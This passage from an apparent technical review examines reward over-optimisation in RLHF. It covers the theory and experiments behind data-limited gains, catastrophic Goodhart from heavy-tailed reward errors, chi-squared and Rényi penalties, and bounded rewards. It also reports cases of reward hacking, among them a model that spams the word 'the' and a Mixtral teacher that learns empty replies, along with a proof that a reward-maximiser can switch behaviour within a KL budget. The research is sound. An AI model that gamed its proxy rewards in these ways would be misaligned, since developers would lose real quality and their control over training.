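The ceiling from the data depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. The $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different answers and carry no information about any other answer, whose expected reward is still $\mu$. A generator can therefore do no better than pick the highest-reward answer among those that are both relevant and included, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of these. The expected maximum of $N$ independent normal rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and much the same calculation as before gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. No reward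 model trained on these comparisons can beat this ceiling, however well its developers train it.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that one can come close to the bound. Take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and yields a complete ranking. A generator that exploits this ranking gains at least a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

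The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so for large budgets and datasets the achievable gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. Noisy comparisons change the constant but not the form.

#### The budget for a given dataset

Setting $p = 1$, so that every answer is relevant to every prompt, gives these figures:

| Comparisons | $\log(1+2M)$ | Ceiling on the gain | Equivalent best-of-n |
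|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 standard deviations | about 16,000 samples |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 standard deviations | about 1.6 million samples |

A hundred times as much data allows 4.6 more nats of KL divergence and raises the ceiling by 24 per cent. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget $K$ close to $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

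The difficulty is $p$, which measures how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. With $p = 0.01$, 300,000 comparisons support only 8.7 nats, the same as 3,000 comparisons with $p = 1$.

The theorem is also better at explaining why gains level off than why quality falls. The proof takes the proxy to be the expected reward given the comparisons, so a generator's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. With such a proxy, raising the budget can't lower quality. Quality falls only when the proxy is wrong in ways that its training data would not justify, as real reward models often are.

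#### Testing the law

The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers by the formula for the KL-penalised optimum.

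With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for a line in $M$. The line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained about 95 per cent or more when the researchers changed the proxy's size, used tilting, or added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

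These results are strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root in $\sqrt{\log M}$. A straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent of the variation in the first test, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better, and the differences were statistically significant when the labels were noiseless. Each fit used ten models and had two free constants, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the height predicted by the theorem.

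The fits also don't test the advice about $K$, because they describe the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurred. The best of 8,192 answers is only 8.0 nats from the base model. If $p$ were 1, the theorem's ceiling would therefore stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, where the budget becomes the tighter limit. The measured gains, however, kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either $p$ was far smaller than 1 (at most about 0.005 if the data were the limit throughout), or the gains were well below the ceiling.

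A larger gap between the theorem and the experiment concerns generalisation. In the theorem, an answer that appears in no comparison contributes nothing to the gain. The experiment used new test prompts, so none of the answers the proxies chose among had appeared in their training data, and the whole gain came from generalisation. The mathematical model represents generalisation only loosely, through $p$. The gold scores were also not normally distributed. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. They did not train a generator or collect human preferences, and they name both as next steps.

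A developer can still infer from the law that each tenfold increase in comparisons should support about 2.3 more nats. But the starting point depends on $p$, so the developer would first have to measure where quality peaks for at least one dataset.

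## When rare outputs carry enormous reward errors: a proof that a small KL divergence is not enough

Aouad and colleagues' ceiling, a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a budget of $K$ nats, assumes normally distributed rewards. A proxy reward can have a very different distribution if it makes huge errors on a few rare outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the ceiling can then disappear. However small the KL budget, a generator can stay within it and earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its true reward barely changes. They named this outcome after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

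### Light and heavy tails

The proof depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that an output of the base model has a reward above $t$. The distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Power-law tails such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-2}$ are heavy, and so is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. With the tail $t^{-2}$, one output in 10,000 has a reward above 100, compared with about one in $10^{43}$ with the tail $e^{-t}$.

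### A high average at almost no divergence

The first theorem starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Choose a threshold $t$ and a constant $c$, and raise the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions. Then scale down all the other probabilities to make room. The raised rewards all exceed $t$, so they contribute at least $c$ to the mean, and the loss from the scaling vanishes as $t$ grows. The divergence from the original distribution is

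$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

The second term goes to zero, and for large $t$ the first is less than $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the first term also goes to zero. Since $c$ can be any number, the mean can be arbitrarily high.

With $c = 10$ and the tail $t^{-2}$, only one output in 100 million exceeds the threshold $t = 10{,}000$. The construction raises this to one in a thousand, which increases the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. With the tail $e^{-t}$, raising the probability to one in a thousand also adds about 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

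| Threshold $t$ | New probability above $t$ | Cost with tail $t^{-2}$ | Cost with tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

A larger penalty coefficient $\beta$ does not help. If the average reward can be arbitrarily high at a tiny divergence, then the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence has no maximum, whatever $\beta$ is. In the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite.

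This theorem concerns distributions of rewards, but a language model sets only the probabilities of its next token. Kwa and colleagues therefore extended the theorem by multiplying the probability of every complete text that scores above $t$ by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. Because the factor depends only on the score, the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of rewards. A generator reproduces the reweighted distribution if it gives each next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The argument requires only that the reward depend on the finished text and that adding a given token to a given text always produce the same result. It does not show that a network of realistic size could represent such a generator, which would have to predict from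 unfinished text whether the final text will score above $t$.

The effect on the true reward depends on the tail of its own distribution. If that tail is light, a small divergence can't move the average far. For a normally distributed true reward, the inequality behind the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ ceiling applies in both directions, so 0.0105 nats can raise or lower the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations. The generator in the example produces an ordinary output 999 times in 1,000 and an extreme one the other time. "Catastrophic" therefore means that training improved the true reward little or not at all, even though the proxy reward rose sharply. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this need not be reward hacking, because the true reward need not fall below the base policy's.

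### When the errors are light-tailed and independent

The conclusion is the opposite if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. Write the proxy reward as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. The true reward therefore rises as much as it would with a perfect proxy, and if the true reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light tails, but it requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. If the errors have tail $e^{-t}$, $Z$ is infinite when $\beta$ is 1 or less.

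Heavy-tailed reward errors cause much the same problem without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to the base model's level, because a very high proxy reward is almost always due to a huge error.

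Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n, for $n$ up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which have heavy tails, it rose and then fell, and in five of six combinations the fall began at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection barely raised the true reward at any $n$.

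### Tests on real reward models

Strictly speaking, a real reward model can't have a heavy tail. Its limited context window allows only a finite number of inputs, so its scores have a maximum. The theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were more spread out than a normal distribution and were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the results on written texts,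 because nobody would start from a base model that produces random tokens.

Samples of this size say little about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. The team therefore also ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. If a generator used this string 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would be

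$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and its average reward would rise by 0.01 × 1.90, or 0.019. (The paper prints 0.02571, which does not match the scores it lists.) For the same 13.35 nats, a generator could draw all its answers from the best one in 600,000. A rare output is a cheap exploit only if its extra reward is large compared with the negative logarithm of its probability. Here the extra reward was 1.9 points and the negative logarithm about 1,340 nats.

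The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a later attack did better. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, passing the generator's token IDs directly to the reward model without the prompt. Generators trained this way can produce nonsense that scores very highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, although that alone does not make them heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense.

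### Would training find such a generator?

The theorem proves that bad generators exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed $\beta$, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both grow without limit, and then the true reward may grow too. They are more concerned about methods that hold the divergence near a target, such as Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive coefficient. Under these methods, a generator can raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to keep the divergence near the target it must either exploit less often or let the quality of its other outputs drop. Once exploits supply most of the reward, letting quality drop loses less reward than exploiting less often.

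They produced the effect deliberately in one small experiment. A reward model supplied the true reward for a language model with 1 billion parameters, and the proxy reward was this true reward plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained the language model using PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later it was full of the word, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. This exploit was probably easy to find because a few extra uses of "the" already raised the score. If only one exact string of 100 tokens raised the score, training could not reach the exploit through such small improvements.

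The reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, which is probably not the case in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is zero except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and there it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. Yet nearly all outputs with very high proxy scores have a true reward of at most 1, and raising the score threshold further does not change this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the reward models that Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed.

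### Penalising the probability ratio itself

A KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, which is why making a very rare output common costs so little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ falls as $t^{-3}$, and the construction again makes rewards above 10,000 more likely, raising their probability to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

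By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, its average under the trained model can differ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the trained model from the reference. Bounding this divergence therefore limits how much the average proxy reward can rise, even under a heavy tail, provided the variance is finite. The tail $t^{-2}$ narrowly fails this condition.

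Laidlaw and colleagues used the same inequality to set a floor under the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has variance $1 - r^2$, and its average can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

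If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r$ of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a gain of 0.9 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees a gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations in the true reward. The proof does not require independent errors, but it does require a positive correlation, finite variances and a trained policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does. The guarantee may also be useless, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. Developers also have to estimate $r$, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

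#### Where a policy ends up

One way to compare policies is by occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy goes through over time. A KL penalty on actions only compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that comparison, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent when a language model gets its reward after writing one complete answer. Penalising KL on occupancy instead does not by itself fix the problem of heavy-tailed reward errors, because Kwa and colleagues' result applies to that penalty too.

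Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy divergence with a discriminator. Their penalty grows with the exponential of the discriminator's log-odds, so it has no upper limit, unlike ORGAN's. They trained policies on five tasks and measured the true reward, using a gold reward model for the language task.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
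| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Chi-squared on occupancy gave the higher true reward in every row, but chi-squared was not always the main reason. In glucose control, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, so nearly all the benefit came from using occupancy. Chi-squared mattered more in the tomato game. The language model's improvement of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 spread between random seeds under the KL penalty. Each figure is for the coefficient that gave the best true reward, but developers would not normally be able to measure true reward.

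#### Chi-squared preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, adds the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's implied reward, which becomes

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

This corresponds to penalising half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimum can multiply an output's probability by at most roughly $1 + R/\beta$, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can approach $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, these factors are 10 and about 8,100.

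Part of that difference arises because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$. For a fairer comparison, we can use the three-output example from the discussion of Sequence Tutor, with each penalty set so that training multiplies the better output's probability, relative to the ordinary one's, by 1.64. The exploit then gets 6.4 per cent of the total probability under the KL penalty and 0.75 per cent under χPO's mixed penalty. The mixed penalty therefore restrains the exploit much more for the same improvement among ordinary outputs.

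The theorem for χPO limits how far the trained generator's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. With $n$ preference comparisons, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is one plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Given enough comparisons, the generator can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the known guarantees depend on how well the data cover every policy it might learn, including very strange ones.

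Huang and colleagues assume that true rewards lie in a fixed range, that the chance of one answer being preferred to another is determined by the difference between their rewards, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The first assumption excludes heavy-tailed true rewards. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5, so the bound is better evidence of how the error scales than of how large it is.

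The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At the usual setting, one pass through the data with $\beta = 0.05$, χPO won 56.5 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 per cent, which is not a significant difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 per cent and DPO 38.0 per cent. After four passes with $\beta = 0.005$, χPO won 51.6 per cent and DPO 0.5 per cent. So χPO hardly improved the best result, but it made a bad choice of settings much less damaging.

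#### Rényi divergence

Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$. For any $\alpha$ above 1, a fixed limit on this divergence provably allows only a finite gain in reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/k)^\theta}$ for some positive $k$ and $\theta$. This condition covers heavy tails such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ but not power laws, although a Cauchy-Schwarz argument covers power laws with finite variance when $\alpha$ is 2. The theorem limits how far the proxy reward can inflate, but does not show that the true reward improves.

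In their main experiment, the researchers made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. They trained a language model on these scores and tracked how a stronger reward model scored its outputs. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, whereas under a Rényi penalty with $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. The token-level attack gave a similar contrast. But every run used the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a larger KL coefficient could also provide.

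### Bounding the reward

A simpler remedy is to limit the reward. If the proxy reward always lies in an interval of width $R$, then by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of $K$ nats can raise its average by at most $R\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.01 nats this is 7 per cent of the interval, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. The limit has to apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average makes matters worse, because the generator gains little from a higher average and can reduce its penalty by moving back towards the base model.

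Bounding the reward discards useful information when extreme rewards are real. Financial returns have heavy tails, for example, and a trading system's clipped reward penalises a ruinous loss no more than a large one. Ordinary over-optimisation can also still occur, since the exploit in the three-output example needed a reward of only 10 to dominate.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, scores an answer as

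$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. An absurdly high score earns hardly more than a very good one. In the three-output example, with the ordinary output as the reference and the same factor of 1.64, the exploit's share under a KL penalty would fall from 6.4 to 0.23 per cent.

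The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than this example might suggest, because it doesn't involve the true reward. If the reward at every step is below 1 in absolute value and future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound helps to stabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards.

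The experimental results were better than the theory requires. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. After correction for length, the trained model won 70.8 per cent of comparisons when trained on the new reward and 0.1 per cent when trained on the raw one. Rescaling rewards to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0 per cent. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of the mean gave 0.0 per cent, perhaps because the permitted range rose with the mean. The new reward made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, so much of its benefit under PPO may come from a more stable critic rather than protection against extreme errors.

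*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adjusts the reward to account for possible errors in the reward model and omits the KL penalty. It assumes that the scores for all possible answers to a prompt are wrong by at most $\delta$ in total. The method minimises the worst possible regret, which is the gap between the generator and the best policy under the true scores. For a given generator, the worst case puts the whole error on the answer whose score minus $\delta$ times its probability is largest. In practice, the method adds a bonus to the reward for such answers. The gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

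This guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is at least as large as the actual errors, and we can't assume that when rare outputs have enormous errors. In the three-output example, the ideal solution gives the exploit all the probability unless $\delta$ exceeds 8. A very large $\delta$ is no safer for text, because the solution then gives nearly equal probability to every possible answer, and most strings of tokens are gibberish.

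## When the reference model is only an imitation of the people it should resemble

Limiting the reward does not help if the reference model is a poor guide to what people would do. Developers penalise divergence from a base model because they trust, at least in some respects, the people whose behaviour it learned to predict, but the penalty only measures distance from the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that an agent can stay fairly close to an ideal imitation of people and still do things that none of them would do. Their result holds for rewards between 0 and 1, so it does not depend on the enormous reward errors behind catastrophic Goodhart.

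### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the people

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: two towns that each lie a mile from a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence offers no such guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues' first proposition proves this with a coin. Let the trusted policy always produce tails. An imitator that has seen only tails, but cannot rule out heads, gives heads a probability of 0.005. Let the agent copy the imitator exactly. In nats, the three divergences are

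$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{trusted}) = \infty$$

The agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because the agent sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does. A more accurate imitator would not change this unless its probability of heads were exactly zero. This agent produces heads only once in 200 tosses, but an agent rewarded for heads could produce them every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of just ln 200, or 5.3 nats.

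Likelihood training reduces only the first of these divergences, and that divergence hardly changes when a model gives a little probability to things people never do. Developers can't simply switch to the divergence they care about. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that computing a policy's divergence from an expert requires access to the expert's policy, but demonstrations are enough to evaluate the divergence in the other direction.

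### How a reward-maximiser can exploit an ideal predictor

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s that predicts better than any real predictor. It uses every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those with shorter descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the shortest program for a million random coin tosses must almost always contain nearly the whole list.

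Each hypothesis is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next action, and a program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. After each action, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

In the theorem, trusted people choose the early actions. An agent then takes over and tries to maximise a utility $U$, such as its total reward. At some point an unprecedented event $E$ occurs, meaning that nothing in the history so far fits its description. For example, Cohen and colleagues consider the event that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

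For any program in the mixture, we can write a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on searches for actions that bring nearly the highest possible utility. The twin needs extra code to recognise $E$, compute $U$ and run the search. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

Data from before $E$ cannot change that ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions throughout. Every program has such a twin, so when $E$ happens the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, however many human actions the predictor has seen. For any later sequence of actions $a$, therefore,

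$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the reward-maximising policy. The ratio $\pi^*(a)/\xi(a)$ is never above $2^{\Delta}$, so the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the imitator is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats for the rest of the agent's life. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where its proof multiplies, which gives a looser but still valid bound.)

The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

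Here $d$ is a constant for the search and the switching code, $v$ is a target just below the best achievable utility, and $h$ is the history so far. The third term is needed because the search uses the product of $v$ and the probability of $h$ to determine when to stop. Choosing $v$ carefully can keep this term small. For example, if $h$ has a probability of about $2^{-10^9}$, some $v$ between half the maximum and the maximum makes the product a power of two, and its exponent takes only about 40 bits to write down.

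Most of the KL penalty comes at the switch. Once reward-maximising actions appear in the history, the twins gain weight because they predict those actions better than the other programs do, so the imitator soon assigns higher probability to further reward-maximising actions. The agent can also save its KL budget by behaving like the imitator until something simple and new happens.

With $\Delta$ at 30 bits, the twins would hold about a billionth of the weight. Sampling actions from the imitator would produce the switch about once in a billion attempts, but an agent with a budget of 20.8 nats could make it every time. The danger in the theorem comes from adding an optimiser that searches for the imitator's least human possibilities, so Cohen can still defend imitation on its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator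 of humans would very likely not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation.

### Why more imitation data helps so slowly

More examples of human behaviour make the imitator more accurate, but they do not by themselves justify a larger KL budget, because the weight of the twins does not depend on the number of examples. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that those still unprecedented take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event of the past month.

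They prove that the growth is extremely slow. The event "step number $T$ has arrived" happens once and takes about $K(T)$ bits to describe. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so even after a trillion steps, a simple event such as the arrival of the ten-trillionth step is still to come. The complexity of the simplest event still to come therefore grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, by comparison, the budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

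However, the proof includes events no matter how far in the future they are, so the proposition does not show that simple new events will happen soon. An agent that has to wait until step $10^{100}$ is no threat to anyone. Cohen and colleagues rely on experience to argue that such events will happen soon. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still constantly encounter unprecedented road conditions.

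Changing the measure of distance could make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. In the three-output example from the discussion of Sequence Tutor, a limit of 0.1 on this distance lets the generator move a tenth of its total probability from the ordinary output to the exploit. The exploit's share rises from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent, and the better output gains nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove in general that, under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the given reward become more likely. This happens even if the reference is the trusted policy itself, because moving probability to an impossible action adds no more to the distance than moving the same amount to a common one. A finite KL divergence at least excludes anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

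### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The researchers looked for the same weakness in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens, and the untuned model played the student. After each student reply, a classifier scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The untuned model was also the reference for the teacher's KL divergence.

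They first tried PPO with the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a KL limit into the network. At each token, the network set the fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and a search then found the mixture of tuned and original probabilities that used that amount. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per conversation and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

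With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more rewards. It used much of its budget in the first few replies. After that, the empty replies already in the transcript made more of them likely, so the teacher could continue while using few additional nats. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it on the same strategy but could not keep every reply empty.

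The silence made the conversations worse. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untuned model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7 per cent.

A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a tuned model to always show behaviour that the reference model shows in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of conversations. They infer that the tuned teacher diverged more from the people behind the data than from the reference model. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no way to measure the divergence from those people.

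The experiment supports two parts of the argument. The model allowed simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and an agent trained on a reward found and amplified that behaviour for a largely one-off KL penalty. The experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a reward. It also involved no unprecedented event of the kind in the theorem, and language models' tendency to continue repetition may be enough to explain the result. Because the reward did not directly depend on what the teacher wrote, only the KL penalty kept the teaching sensible, much as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with positive tone.

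### From an ideal predictor to a real network

The theorem's practical importance depends on the size of $\Delta$, for which Cohen and colleagues give no figure. They call $d$ small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 100 bytes of extra code would be 800 bits, which gives a bound of about 555 nats, far above the budgets in the experiment. The number of nats actually needed could be much lower, since a model that predicts how people plan may already contain something like a search. Still, the theorem alone does not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe.

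If an agent takes a million actions, a bound of 555 nats averages less than 0.0006 nats per action, so a per-token limit that seems strict could easily permit the switch. A penalty coefficient has the same weakness. If switching adds a one-time 20 nats to the KL divergence and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 2 points. Behaviour that gains an extra 0.01 points per step offsets this after 200 steps and comes out ahead from then on.

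Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of length by retraining their agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies still became more frequent with a total budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. They advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token. The total matters most for agents that work on one long task. If a chatbot starts every conversation with a blank history, the switch adds to the divergence again each time.

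Real networks also differ from the ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues cite the view that neural networks generalise well because they roughly favour short programs, but this doesn't show that a trained network gives weight to anything like the twins in the proof. Training may also fail to find the bad policy, as with catastrophic Goodhart, because PPO makes small improvements to what the agent already does, whereas the agent in the proof searches all possibilities. The researchers consider both Mixtral and their training method too weak to validate the theory directly.

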